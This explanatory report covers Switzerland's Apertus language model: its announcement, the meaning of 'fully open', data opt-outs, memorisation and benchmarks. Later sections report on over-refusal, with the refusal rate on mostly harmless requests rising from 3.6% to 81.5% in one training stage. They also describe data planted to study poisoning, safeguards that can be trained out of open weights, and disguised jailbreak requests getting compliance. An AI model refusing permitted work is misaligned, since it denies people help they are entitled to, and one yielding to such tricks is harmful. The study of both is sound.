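# Imanol Schlag, the Swiss AI Initiative and the July 2025 announcement of a fully open Swiss language model

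## Schlag's role and what was announced in July 2025

Imanol Schlag is a research scientist at the ETH AI Center in Zurich and one of three leaders of the project behind Apertus, a large language model from Switzerland's public universities. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word; further training turns it into a chatbot that follows instructions. On 9 July 2025 ETH Zurich and EPFL, the country's two federal institutes of technology, announced that they would release the model in late summer, but did not introduce the name Apertus until the release.

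The press release, *A language model built for the public good* (Meyer and Anchisi, 2025), announced that the model would come in two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers adjusted during training, and anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture can run it. The training text came to over 15 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Both versions would carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. The universities would also publish the source code and make the training data "transparent and reproducible", and on that basis they called the model fully open.

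The release said the larger version would rank "among the most powerful fully open models worldwide". That comparison excluded Meta's Llama models and the Chinese DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose makers share the weights but not the training data, as well as ChatGPT and its commercial rivals. The release gave no test scores and described the model as still in final testing, so readers in July could not check for themselves how good it was. According to an editor's note in EPFL AI Center's *A language model built for the public good*, the Lausanne copy of the release, an earlier English version had claimed "fluency" in over 1,000 languages, which the editors soon changed to "capability".

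The universities timed the news to the International Open-Source LLM Builders Summit (LLM stands for large language model), which their two AI centres had hosted in Geneva earlier that week. About 50 initiatives and organisations working on open models and trustworthy AI saw a preview there. The Swiss National AI Institute's *International Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* gives 9 February 2026 as the date of the second summit, in Lausanne, and a third followed in September 2026.

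### The programme behind the model

The Swiss model came out of the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme on large AI models that ETH Zurich and EPFL launched in December 2023 and lead jointly. The launch announcement, preserved in EPFL AI Center's *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI* (2024), set the aim of making Switzerland a leading hub for transparent and reliable AI. It listed new language models first, then specialised models for fields such as robotics, medicine and climate science. Jan Hesthaven, then EPFL's provost, said that everyone must be able to understand how the models were trained and on what sort of data. Openness was therefore an aim of the programme from its start, a year and a half before the July announcement.

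The initiative started with a grant of ten million GPU hours on Alps, the new supercomputer of the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. A GPU is the kind of chip on which researchers train AI models. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, so a single chip would have needed more than 1,100 years to use up the grant.

Sources differ by a few months on when the Swiss AI Initiative began. ZHAW's *CAI contributes to Swiss Open LLM release*, from the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, dates the initiative to August 2023. The software company Panter, which hosted a talk by Schlag, gives October. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026) gives December on its website, and GGBA's *EPFL and ETHZ unite to establish the “Swiss AI Initiative”* (2023), a notice from a regional investment agency, reported the launch on 6 December. These dates probably conflict less than they seem to. According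 to the launch announcement, more than 75 professors had signed up "over the past few months", so researchers were organising well before the public launch in December, which is the date the universities use.

On 3 October 2024, as The Swiss Times' *ETH Zurich and EPFL establish new national AI institute* (2024) reported, the two universities gave the initiative a permanent structure by founding the Swiss National AI Institute, which now runs it. That autumn, the ETH Board, which governs ETH Zurich, EPFL and four federal research institutes, allocated the initiative 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028. This averages five million francs a year and has to fund more than the language model. ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland* adds that the universities and outside funders contribute too. Both universities staff the institute's boards equally,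 and the executive directors of their AI centres, Alexander Ilic in Zurich and Scarlet Schwiderski-Grosche in Lausanne, manage it together.

The initiative includes over 800 researchers, 70 of them professors, at more than ten Swiss academic institutions. The EPFL AI Center's *Swiss AI Initiative* lists five strands of work on models for particular domains and five on the foundations of large models, each with its own scientific leads. The programme also gives outside projects computing time on Alps through regular calls for proposals. The figure of 800, often quoted alongside the language model, covers the whole programme, and the model's own team was much smaller.

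### Schlag's title and the division of labour

Schlag co-leads the programme's language-model project, while other people head the initiative as a whole. His title varies between sources. In June 2025 Panter introduced him as "Tech Lead" at the ETH AI Center and co-lead of the initiative's language-model division. The July press release described him as "leading the effort alongside" Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi, both professors at EPFL. In September 2025 the EPFL AI Center's *Apertus*, which announced the finished model, called him "technical lead of the LLM project". In his talk slides, *Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026), he calls himself "Co-lead of Apertus".

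The model's technical report, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, names Bosselut, Jaggi and Schlag as "Leads", in alphabetical order. It does not support the impression, which the July sentence could give if read alone, that Schlag was the senior figure and the professors assisted him. The September announcement also shows that Schlag's remit was limited to the model. His title covers only the model, while Bosselut is also named co-lead of the Swiss AI Initiative and Jaggi is listed as a member of its steering committee. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which announced an updated model, still names the same three as leaders.

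The technical report lists 102 people: the three leads, a core team of 17, 70 further contributors and 12 advisers. Fourteen of the core team are affiliated with EPFL and six with ETH Zurich (three with both), so Schlag, the only lead from Zurich, was working with a team based largely in Lausanne. An appendix groups people by area of work, with some listed in several areas.

| Area | People | Task |
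|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12 | Training the base model on the full body of text |
| Pretraining data | 25 | Collecting and filtering that text |
| Post-training | 35 | Teaching the base model to follow instructions |
| Evaluations | 19 | Testing the results |
| Infrastructure | 16 | Running the supercomputer and its software |
| Advisers | 12 | Scientific, technical and legal advice |
| Project leadership | 3 | Bosselut, Jaggi and Schlag |

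All but one member of the infrastructure group worked at CSCS, and two of the advisers, David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi, came from the law firm Vischer. The appendix lists Schlag, Bosselut and Jaggi only under project leadership, so it does not show how Schlag's role as "technical lead" differed from the other two leaders' roles.

Schlag did technical work on the model as well as managing. He and Allen Hao Huang of the core team developed xIELU, an activation function the model uses (the formula that each layer of a neural network applies to its intermediate results). He also co-authored the team's studies on websites that refuse AI crawlers and on how models memorise their training text, and both shaped how the team prepared the data and ran the training.

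Schlag sat on the scientific committee of the second builders' summit with Bosselut, Joost VandeVondele of CSCS and Valentina Pyatkin of the American institute Ai2. Participants discussed whether a project like the Swiss model needs a small or a large team. EPFL AI Center's *Open-Source LLM Builders Summit* reports that some wanted a tight core group that could take technical decisions quickly, while others wanted a broad network running experiments in parallel. The Swiss project had tried both at once, with 17 people at the centre and 70 around them.

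### From fast weights to a national model

Before joining the project, Schlag researched the design of neural networks. According to his website, he began with an informatics apprenticeship at a Swiss bank, then took a bachelor's degree in computer science at FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, and a master's in artificial intelligence at St Andrews in Scotland. In May 2023 he defended his doctorate at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, under Jürgen Schmidhuber, an early figure in neural-network research. He had also interned at Meta, Google and Microsoft.

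His thesis was about fast weight programmers. In an ordinary neural network, the weights stay fixed once training ends. In a fast weight programmer, one part of the network keeps rewriting the weights of another part as it reads, so these weights act as a short-term memory. Schlag's best-known design of this kind is the DeltaNet, which, according to his slides, some of the strongest open-weight models now use. Apertus instead uses a standard Transformer, the design that underlies most current language models, with a number of refinements described in its technical report. For a first training run at this scale, the team kept to an architecture that others had already proven. Schlag's doctorate contributed experience with large networks more than a particular design.

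Schlag moved to ETH Zurich in October 2023 for a postdoctoral post with Thomas Hofmann, two months before the initiative's public launch, and became a research scientist at the ETH AI Center in February 2024. He also teaches a master's course there in which students learn to train large networks on Alps. Schlag lists several talks about the initiative, including one to the Swiss publishers' association in May 2024, a keynote at a legal technology conference in March 2025 and a presentation to the European Commission in May 2025. Publishers, lawyers and regulators all had a direct interest in what the model would be trained on, and he spoke to them before there was a model to show.

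### How the team presented it

On 24 June 2025, two weeks before the announcement, Schlag spoke at an evening event hosted by Panter about how a small country could build its own AI. According to Panter's summary, he began with basics such as scaling laws, the observation that language models improve fairly predictably with more data, parameters and computing power. He then said Switzerland was "deliberately setting a counterpoint" to mostly American-influenced models such as ChatGPT and Claude. He objected that these systems lean towards English and American culture, that their owners restrict access, and that outsiders learn little about the training data. He was especially troubled that the makers of models such as Llama no longer always documented how much training text their models had memorised.

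According to the same account, the Swiss model was ready. Schlag said it stood out for its attention to Swiss data protection law and the EU's AI Act. The initiative wanted the model to perform equally well and cost the same to run in every language it supported. This aim is more ambitious than anything in the July press release, which covered only capability. Panter was not a neutral source, since it was helping to organise the Swiss {ai} Weeks, a series of events that September where developers were to try the model.

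According to his website, in July Schlag gave a keynote at the Geneva summit and appeared on *Prompt Zero*, a Swiss German podcast from the newspaper *Blick*.

On 10 July, Schlag's colleague Mennatallah El-Assady, a professor at ETH Zurich, described the model at the United Nations' AI for Good summit in Geneva, in a session that also featured Bernard Maissen, a Swiss state secretary. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025). El-Assady stressed that the model would be open source, "not just open weight", and that the team had documented every step so that others could repeat the work or host the model themselves. Organisations could adapt it instead of paying to train their own. She gave much of the credit to CSCS, which had invested in computing "way before the hype", and to the ETH Board's funding.

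El-Assady also called it the largest truly open language model meant to serve society, and Schlag's website made a similar claim. Whether this is true depends on how one measures size. BLOOM, which the international BigScience project released in 2022, has 176 billion parameters, two and a half times as many as the larger Swiss version, but it was trained on far less text. Hernández-Cano and colleagues count BigScience among the few groups that went beyond releasing weights. The technical report makes the more careful claim that Apertus was the first fully open model to combine 70 billion parameters with training on 15 trillion tokens.

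ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released the model on 2 September 2025, in late summer as promised, and named it Apertus, Latin for "open". It came in the two sizes announced in July. Anyone could download it from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Business customers of the telecoms company Swisscom, the initiative's strategic partner, could also use it on Swisscom's servers. In the announcement, which Swisscom (2025) also published, Schlag dropped the superlative and described Apertus as "among the few fully open LLMs at this scale". The universities offered it as a component for developers, who would have to supply their own servers and user interface before anyone could chat with it.

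## What "fully open" meant, and Schlag's argument for it

Many companies call a language model open when they have published only part of it. In his talk slides, Schlag avoids this ambiguity by sorting developers into three groups according to what they share.

| Group | What outsiders get | Schlag's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | The model's outputs | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Mistral |
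| Open-weight | The weights | Meta (Llama), DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), Google (Gemma), Z.AI (GLM), Mistral |
| Fully open | "Everything" | Swiss AI (Apertus), Ai2 (Olmo), MBZUAI (K2), OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM, AI Singapore (SEA-LION) |

Google and Mistral appear twice because they publish the weights of some models but not others, so the labels apply to individual models rather than companies. Someone using a closed model sends text to the developer's servers and gets text back. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further, but they cannot find out what text it was trained on. With a fully open model, they can also examine the training data and the training code.

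SEA-LION is a doubtful entry. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that AI Singapore adapts Apertus and other existing models to Southeast Asian languages. A version built on Apertus can be fully open, but one built on a model with secret training data cannot be, however much AI Singapore publishes about its own work.

El-Assady made the same distinction with the phrase "not just open weight", meaning that anyone would be able to replicate the model as well as host it. Hosting requires only the weights, so the case for full openness depends on what people gain from being able to replicate the model and inspect the rest of it.

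### Data that others can rebuild

In July the universities promised "transparent and reproducible" training data, which is less than a promise to publish the text itself.

Most of that text was already online. *Apertus tested*, a review by the German technology publisher Heise, lists the main sources as several versions of FineWeb (a cleaned collection of web pages), StarCoder (program code), FineMath and the free part of Common Pile. The Swiss team filtered existing datasets and published the scripts it used. Anyone who runs the scripts on the same datasets should get the same text. A newspaper can therefore check whether its articles went into Apertus by rebuilding the relevant part of the collection and searching it.

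A finished copy of the training data would be easier to audit, but publishing one would make the universities distributors of trillions of words written by other people. Scripts avoid that, but they depend on the original datasets staying online and unchanged. If a host deletes pages after a complaint, a later rebuild will differ slightly. For the 2026 update, the team published a list of all the datasets it used, with versions and licences. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe the list in the update's technical report, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*.

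Rebuilding the data is also much easier than rebuilding the model. According to Schlag, training the 70-billion-parameter version took 4,096 GPUs for three months. El-Assady's "anyone" therefore includes only people with access to a supercomputer, and most outsiders will use the openness to check the team's work rather than repeat it.

Outsiders cannot fully trace one influence on Apertus's behaviour. According to Schlag's slides, the team trained that behaviour without direct human feedback. Instead, it used a range of strong open-weight models to judge possible answers against the Swiss AI Charter, a public statement of how the model should behave. Outsiders can read the charter and, for the 2026 update, download the judged answers, but they cannot examine the data used to train the judging models. Apertus's behaviour therefore depends partly on models that are not fully open.

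### What the team released

The September 2025 release kept the July promise.

| Promised in July | Released in September |
|---|---|
| Weights in two sizes | Base and instruction-following versions of both sizes, plus intermediate checkpoints |
| Source code | Code for pretraining, post-training and evaluation |
| "Transparent and reproducible" training data | Scripts for rebuilding the pretraining data, plus several smaller datasets in full |
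| Documentation of the design, training methods and use | A 119-page technical report, the charter and transparency documents for the EU AI Act |
| Apache 2.0 licence | Apache 2.0 licence |

The team also released intermediate checkpoints, copies of the weights saved partway through training, which the July announcement had not mentioned. The smaller datasets that Hernández-Cano and colleagues list include Romansh training examples, material for African languages, a set of questions about Switzerland, and artificial text that the team planted in the training data to study memorisation and data poisoning.

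One of Schlag's slides is headed "Unparalleled Openness", which is too strong. Heise places Apertus in a small group with Olmo and SmolLM, whose makers also publish everything. A grid elsewhere in Schlag's talk compares Apertus with Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Llama and OpenAI's GPT models, none of which is fully open.

The release of Apertus 1.5 in July 2026 was less complete at first. In the model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the Swiss AI Initiative promised the technical report and intermediate checkpoints "in the coming weeks", and the report came out in October. To download the weights, users must share their email address and accept a usage policy, which the Apache licence alone would not require. These barriers are small, but a reader of Schlag's table would not expect them under "everything".

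### Trust in where a model comes from

In two sentences of the EPFL AI Center's July announcement, Schlag argued that fully open models enable "high-trust applications" and are necessary for research on AI's risks and opportunities, and that transparent processes allow developers to comply with regulation.

A hospital or public office that wants to keep confidential text on its own servers can do so with Qwen or Llama. Full openness also lets users know where the model came from, and the claim about trust depends on this. Samuel Hufschmid, an editor at the Basel news site *Bajour*, told the EPFL AI Center that with Apertus "we know what we're building on". Leslie Teo of AI Singapore gave Ibrahim a similar reason for choosing Apertus, that researchers sometimes need to know exactly which data went into a model.

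A model can behave badly even when people know what went into it, and the Apertus team said so from the start. In their report's safety advisory, Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that the models may invent facts, break down in the middle of a text, or produce toxic and otherwise unsafe output. They tell developers to deploy Apertus only after adapting it extensively to the task and testing it further. Three months after the release, Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus reproduced biases already present in large commercial systems.

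The update fixed some of this. When Xu and colleagues asked the models about things that do not exist, the version with 8 billion parameters (8B) declined to answer 87% of the time, up from 27% for Apertus 1.0. But on short factual questions about real things, the 8B version still gave false answers about 72% of the time, and the 70B version's rate rose from 54% to 60%. A model with these error rates is not high-trust for answering factual questions from memory, however well people know its training data.

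The best reply is that outsiders can investigate an open model's faults. Apertus 1.5's answers sometimes name another company as its maker, more often in some languages than in others. Xu and colleagues suspect that text generated by other chatbots got into the web data. Anyone can test that explanation by searching the datasets, whereas with Llama only Meta could. Schlag's claim holds if "trust" means being able to check a developer's account of a model. Users still have to test whether the model is good enough for a given job.

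### Is full openness necessary for research?

Schlag's word "necessary" is wrong for AI research as a whole, because much safety research needs only the final weights. With those, researchers can try to provoke harmful answers, retrain a model to see whether its safeguards survive, or look for patterns in its internal activity.

Xu and colleagues themselves give an example. Several groups have built hallucination probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity and predict whether its output is made up. The probes worked on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, but at first failed on Apertus because the numbers passing through it grew about a hundredfold towards its deeper layers. Probes worked well on Apertus too once researchers had corrected for this, but Llama was the more convenient model for this line of research.

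Other questions need more than the final weights. Intermediate checkpoints let researchers find out when a behaviour appeared. After training on example answers, Apertus 1.5 8B refused 3.6% of a set of requests that look harmful but mostly are not. By the end of training it refused 81.5%. Xu and colleagues compared the checkpoints and traced most of the rise to a single stage, in which the model is trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Some of the requests do deserve a refusal, so 81.5% overstates the problem, but the refusal rate still rose sharply, and outsiders can now study the stage that caused most of the rise. A company could publish checkpoints like these without its data, but they would be less useful because outsiders couldn't see what the model was trained on between one checkpoint and the next.

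Memorisation is the clearest example in support of Schlag's argument. To measure whether a model reproduces its training text, a researcher has to know what the text was and how often the model was trained on it. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that their training method suppressed word-for-word recall even of passages that Apertus was trained on 128 times. Nobody outside Meta could run that experiment on Llama, which is what troubled Schlag when he spoke at Panter's event in June 2025. But his claim is too broad. Research on how training data shape a model needs fully open models, but much other research does not.

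### Weights that nobody can take back

The most serious objection to openness is that developers cannot take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. If the developers then find a dangerous flaw, they cannot change those copies or switch them off, as a company could with a closed model.

The Apertus team accepts this. Xu and colleagues write that users can train away any safeguard that relies on the model refusing, so the team also tested copies with the refusals removed. People checked by hand whether each release candidate would help someone make weapons or abuse children, and a single serious and likely risk could have stopped the release. The finished 8B version complied with 1.3% of plain harmful requests and 31.5% of those disguised with known tricks. The team says the main protection against misuse is that Apertus is not capable enough to be of much help.

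That protection shrinks as the model improves. According to Schlag's slides, Apertus 2.0 could be up to ten times the size of the first version. *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) reported that open models like Apertus could help defend against cyberattacks, but that criminals could exploit the same abilities.

The danger comes from releasing the weights, so none of this is an argument against publishing data and code specifically. Meta and Alibaba take the same risk with more capable models than Apertus, and outsiders learn less from them. Critics who think nobody should release powerful weights will object to Apertus too, though its present version is a weak example of what worries them.

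### Openness and the law

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. A developer that has documented everything should find this easy. Schlag said that transparency "enables" compliance, which was suitably modest wording.

Yet the summary for Apertus 1.5 earned only middling marks from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, which grades these documents. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) gives it a C for transparency (54%) and a C+ for usefulness (61%). The summary scored full marks on public datasets and data processing. On scraped data it scored about 2% for transparency and zero for usefulness, because the team declared that it had used crawlers but gave no details about them. AIAL found that the summary for Apertus 1.0 had met much the same standard.

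The grades apply to one document, not the whole release, which contains far more information than the law requires. They are still evidence against the idea that openness ensures compliance. A regulator or publisher is more likely to start with the official summary than with a collection of scripts, and the team had left a gap where copyright holders would look first.

The law also demands more than disclosure. A developer can fully document its training text and still have had no right to use it. Data protection law lets people ask for the deletion of their personal information, which is difficult once the weights are public. The Swiss AI Initiative handles such requests by updating its filters and releasing new weights at least twice a year, and it strongly advises users to download them. It provides no output filter between releases and cannot make anyone delete an old copy.

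### How good is the model?

In July, the universities predicted that the 70B version would rank "among the most powerful fully open models". Whether it does depends almost entirely on which models one compares it with. These scores, in per cent, come from Xu and colleagues' report, in which every model answered directly, without first reasoning at length. OLMo, K2 and EuroLLM are fully open, while Llama and Qwen are open-weight.

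| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B | K2-V2 70B | EuroLLM 22B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 88.1 | 69.0 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 31.1 | 71.2 | 90.2 | 88.0 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 27.8 | 52.9 | 65.3 | 72.4 | 38.0 | 59.9 | 74.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 74.5 | 51.6 | 85.0 | 96.2 |
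| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 77.7 | 58.2 | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 71.2 | 66.3 | 74.2 | 74.3 |

Apertus 1.0 trails OLMo 3.1 on every test here except the Swiss one, although OLMo has fewer than half as many parameters. This does not refute the July prediction, because OLMo 3.1 and K2-V2 came out after Apertus 1.0. In September 2025 there were few fully open models of this size, so it was not hard to be "among the most powerful". Hernández-Cano and colleagues went further in their introduction and called Apertus "the leading fully open LLM today". They were more careful in their abstract and in the version they published at the ACL conference in July 2026, where they wrote that Apertus "approaches state-of-the-art results" among fully open models on multilingual tests.

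Schlag's slides also describe Apertus 1.0 as "comparable and competitive" with Meta's Llama 3 family. This is partly true of the smaller base model. In Xu and colleagues' averages, Apertus 1.0 8B is slightly ahead of Llama 3.1 8B on factual knowledge (43.8 against 42.1) and on multilingual tests (50.3 against 47.5), but far behind on reasoning, mathematics and code (34.0 against 45.5). Among the larger models trained to follow instructions, Llama 3.3 was well ahead of Apertus on every test in the table. Someone who wanted a chatbot in 2025 and did not care about the training data had little reason to pick Apertus.

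Apertus 1.5 is much better than its predecessor, and the 8B version improved its standing most. It scores 87.1% on IFEval, the highest of any model in its class in the comparison and ahead of the open-weight Qwen3.5 9B at 84.3%. OLMo 3 7B remains the best of the small fully open models at mathematics and code. Xu and colleagues write that Apertus comes within two or three points of Qwen on multilingual and cultural tests, but this seems to understate the gap. The unweighted average gap across the twelve tests they list is about six points, and the gap on Global-MMLU is 15.

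The 70B version now scores highest of the fully open models on IFEval, but K2-V2 beats it on every other test in the table. Apertus still trails in mathematics with reasoning switched on. On the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, Apertus 1.5 70B solved 28% of the problems, against 80% for OLMo 3.1 and 85% for K2's reasoning model. It is still fair to put Apertus among the stronger fully open models, but not at the top. The Swiss AI Initiative's web page *Open weights, open data, open science* calls it "competitive with top open models at an equivalent scale", which is harder to defend. Qwen3.5 27B is well under half the size and beats Apertus 1.5 70B on all six tests, though only narrowly on IFEval. Xu and colleagues themselves concede that the 70B version trails the best open-weight models in most areas.

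People outside the project have reached similar conclusions. Heise took the team's first technical report as a sign that Apertus could not compete with the state of the art. The Zurich agency Liip tried Apertus 1.5 in a chatbot that answers questions about the city, and compared it with GPT-5.6 Luna. The comparison is demanding, though Luna is the smallest model in its family, as Liip notes in *First impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model*. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Ibrahim that the new version gave more useful answers and more readily admitted when it lacked information. It still lagged on faithfulness, meaning how far the sources support each part of an answer. Liip had not yet used Apertus in any client's project. At least one mistake came from the search software, which had given the model an outdated figure for Zurich's population.

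Artificialy, a company in Ticino, views Apertus more favourably and often prefers it for translation. But its head of language processing, Federico Magnolfi, estimated that Apertus 1.0 was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. His estimate deserves some weight because the firm uses the model and likes it.

Schlag's answer is that "Apertus is not about competing with frontier models from private companies," as he said when the EPFL AI Center announced version 1.5. The aim was trustworthy and transparent AI that organisations could build on. This is consistent with July 2025, when the universities compared their model only with other fully open ones. But a developer who can download Qwen for free still has to decide how much performance to give up for known training data, so it remains unclear how far Apertus can lag behind and still be worth using. Schlag evidently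 thinks the difference matters, because his slides list "reducing the gap with leading open weight models" as a goal for Apertus 2.0. The slides gave its release date as later in 2026, but by September, according to Ibrahim, the official roadmap had moved it to 2027.

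## Lawful data and a thousand languages

The Apertus team published the sources of its training text and left some text out because the owners of many websites refuse AI crawlers. In a July 2025 release, which the EPFL AI Center also published, the universities wrote that respecting these refusals causes "virtually no performance degradation" for "most everyday tasks and general knowledge acquisition".

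A website can ask crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a plain text file that specifies which pages they may collect, but crawlers can ignore it. Two lines, one naming the crawler CCBot and one disallowing the whole site, are enough to opt out of Common Crawl, the non-profit whose archive supplies much of the web text in AI training sets. Common Crawl warns that this also blocks people who use the archive for search indexing, so a site that opts out may become harder to find.

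### The data compliance gap

The evidence for the July claim came from the project's own leaders. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec et al., 2025) measured how much performance a model loses when its developers exclude every site that has opted out. Schlag is the last of the paper's seven authors and supervised the work jointly with Jaggi and Bosselut.

They call this loss the data compliance gap. To measure it, they train one model on all available text and an otherwise identical model only on text from sites that allow AI crawlers. The gap is the difference between the two models' test scores, and it can vary with the task, model size and amount of training.

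Fan and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed every site that was blocking AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut 8% of the tokens. They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, on 100 billion tokens each. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not these had opted out, which cut another 4%.

| Test (% correct) | All data | Opt-outs removed | Opt-outs and news removed |
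|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 70.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| Everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA) | 20.8 | 20.2 | 20.6 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (Winogrande) | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of all ten tests | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

The model trained without the opted-out sites scored slightly higher on average, but only because of Winogrande. On the other nine tests it averaged 0.3 points lower. Both differences are too small to matter. A bigger problem is that models this small were guessing on some of the tests. Guessing gives 20% on CommonsenseQA, which offers five answers, and 50% on Winogrande, which offers two. If neither model can do a test, comparing their scores on it doesn't show whether the missing text would have helped. The result is convincing for easy factual questions but weak evidence about anything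 harder.

On a separate set of factual questions, however, the model without the opted-out sites did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead it. Removing all the news publishers made almost no difference, even on questions about politics and changing facts. Fan and colleagues think this is because other sites repeat the news. They found long passages matching *New York Times* text in 0.35% of the documents in the full collection, and in 0.27% after they removed the opted-out sites.

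In a second experiment, they imitated a developer who gains access to blocked content late in training. They took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on another 100 billion, with or without some of the largest blocked sites. Only the medical sites, among them WebMD and the JAMA Network, helped consistently. Adding these sites raised the score on PubMedQA, a test based on biomedical research papers, from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on questions about public health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%. In a shorter run, the PubMedQA score did not improve. The comparison with news is also uneven, because the nine medical sites supplied about 10 billion tokens and the ten news sites about 1 billion.

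A gap of two points is small, but mistakes in medicine are serious, and the July release did not mention it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom could fairly call that an everyday task. The universities have since worked specifically on medicine. Schlag's slides list health among the subjects that were to get extra training text in Apertus 1.5, and Netzwoche's *EPFL macht Apertus und Co. fit für das Gesundheitswesen* (2026) reported on Meditron FO, EPFL's framework for building fully open medical models, partly on Apertus.

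Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their results have limits. The larger Apertus has 47 times as many parameters as their models and was trained on 150 times as much text as the ones in the table. Larger models retain more of their training data, so they might lose more when good sources disappear. Testing this would require training a second 70-billion-parameter model with the blocked sites included, which would be very expensive and contrary to the project's purpose. The study also captures a single moment. Opt-outs have spread quickly since mid-2023, and the experiment without news worked because many smaller sites still repeated what the publishers had reported. If those sites opt out too, the gap could grow.

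### How the team cleaned the text

Common Crawl follows the robots.txt rules in place when it visits a site. If a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles from 2015 remain in the archive, and most developers still use them. The Apertus team applied the later block to the older text as well.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ranked web domains by how much text they contributed and took the top million in English and the top million in other languages. They downloaded the January 2025 robots.txt file of every domain they could still reach. Where a file blocked AI crawlers, they deleted that site's text from all the crawls between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages. The website for *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* offers other developers the resulting lists, which contain more than 487,000 English and 333,000 multilingual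 domains.

The team counted a site's text as usable if the site had no readable robots.txt file, which is a generous assumption. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, studied 203 professional artists and found strong demand for tools like robots.txt, but many of the artists did not know how to use them or had no control over their own sites' settings. Publishers have also sent legal opt-out requests to Common Crawl, which published a list of them because many users of its archive did not know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). The list appeared two weeks after the release of Apertus, too late for the first version. The filter also misses newspaper articles copied onto blogs that allow crawlers.

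The team then removed some personal data, using software that replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with neutral markers. The software recognised these by their fixed formats, so it left in names and life stories, which have none. The team skipped this step for code and mathematics, where the software raised too many false alarms.

The team trained toxicity classifiers in nine languages and deleted the 5% of documents in each that scored worst. This removed the same share from each language regardless of how toxic its web pages were overall. Text in the other 1,800 or so languages was not filtered for toxicity.

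### The Goldfish objective

Even permitted text can cause problems if a model reproduces it word for word. To prevent this, the team trained Apertus with a variant of the Goldfish objective, a 2024 method that leaves small gaps in what the model learns.

In ordinary training, a model reads a passage, predicts each token from the ones before it, and adjusts its weights according to its errors. The Goldfish objective ignores the errors on some tokens. For example, if it skips "hall" in the sentence "The old clock in the hall stopped at midnight", the model still reads "hall" before predicting "stopped", but training doesn't correct its guess at the word after "The old clock in the". If someone later asks it to continue the sentence from that point, it has to guess, and may well write "kitchen" or "tower".

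Apertus skipped about 0.3 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens, or one in 50, so a 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If the model predicted each missing token correctly half the time, it would get all ten right about once in a thousand attempts.

The method must skip the same tokens every time the passage appears in training, or the model would learn on the second pass the tokens skipped on the first. The method therefore uses the preceding 50 tokens to decide whether to skip the next one, so the same 50 tokens always lead to the same decision.

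To test this, the team planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, between one and 128 times each. They then gave the finished models the start of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens with the original, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average was about 0.18, the same as for passages that were not in the training data. The models often got stuck in loops, which could have hidden memorised text, so the team repeated the test with a setting that produces more varied text. The 70B model then scored 0.175 on passages outside the training data and 0.180 on those planted 128 times. This is strong evidence that the method works on ordinary prose.

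The method failed on famous texts. The overlap was 0.7 or more in 22 of 10,672 passages, all from works such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web holds many copies of these works, with different line breaks and spacing. A change to just one of the preceding 50 tokens can change which token is left out of training, so the model learns from one copy the word that it missed in another.

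Those 22 passages are only 0.2% of the total, and none is under copyright. But copyrighted lyrics to popular songs also circulate in many slightly different copies, and the test with planted books does not show how Apertus handles them.

The unqualified claim of "No memorisation" on one of Schlag's slides is therefore wrong. Hernández-Cano and colleagues support the narrower claim that Apertus very rarely recites long passages word for word. They did not test for close paraphrase, which can also infringe copyright.

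### Opt-outs, permission and the law

The same slide includes the promise "no illegal data". Respecting opt-outs does not establish that the data was legal or that the team had permission to use it. The team selected program code and the examples for later training by licence, but most of the web text came from sites whose owners had not refused. The filter can also remove text that anyone may reuse. For example, BioMed Central, one of the largest blocked medical sites, is an open-access publisher, and most of its articles carry licences that allow copying.

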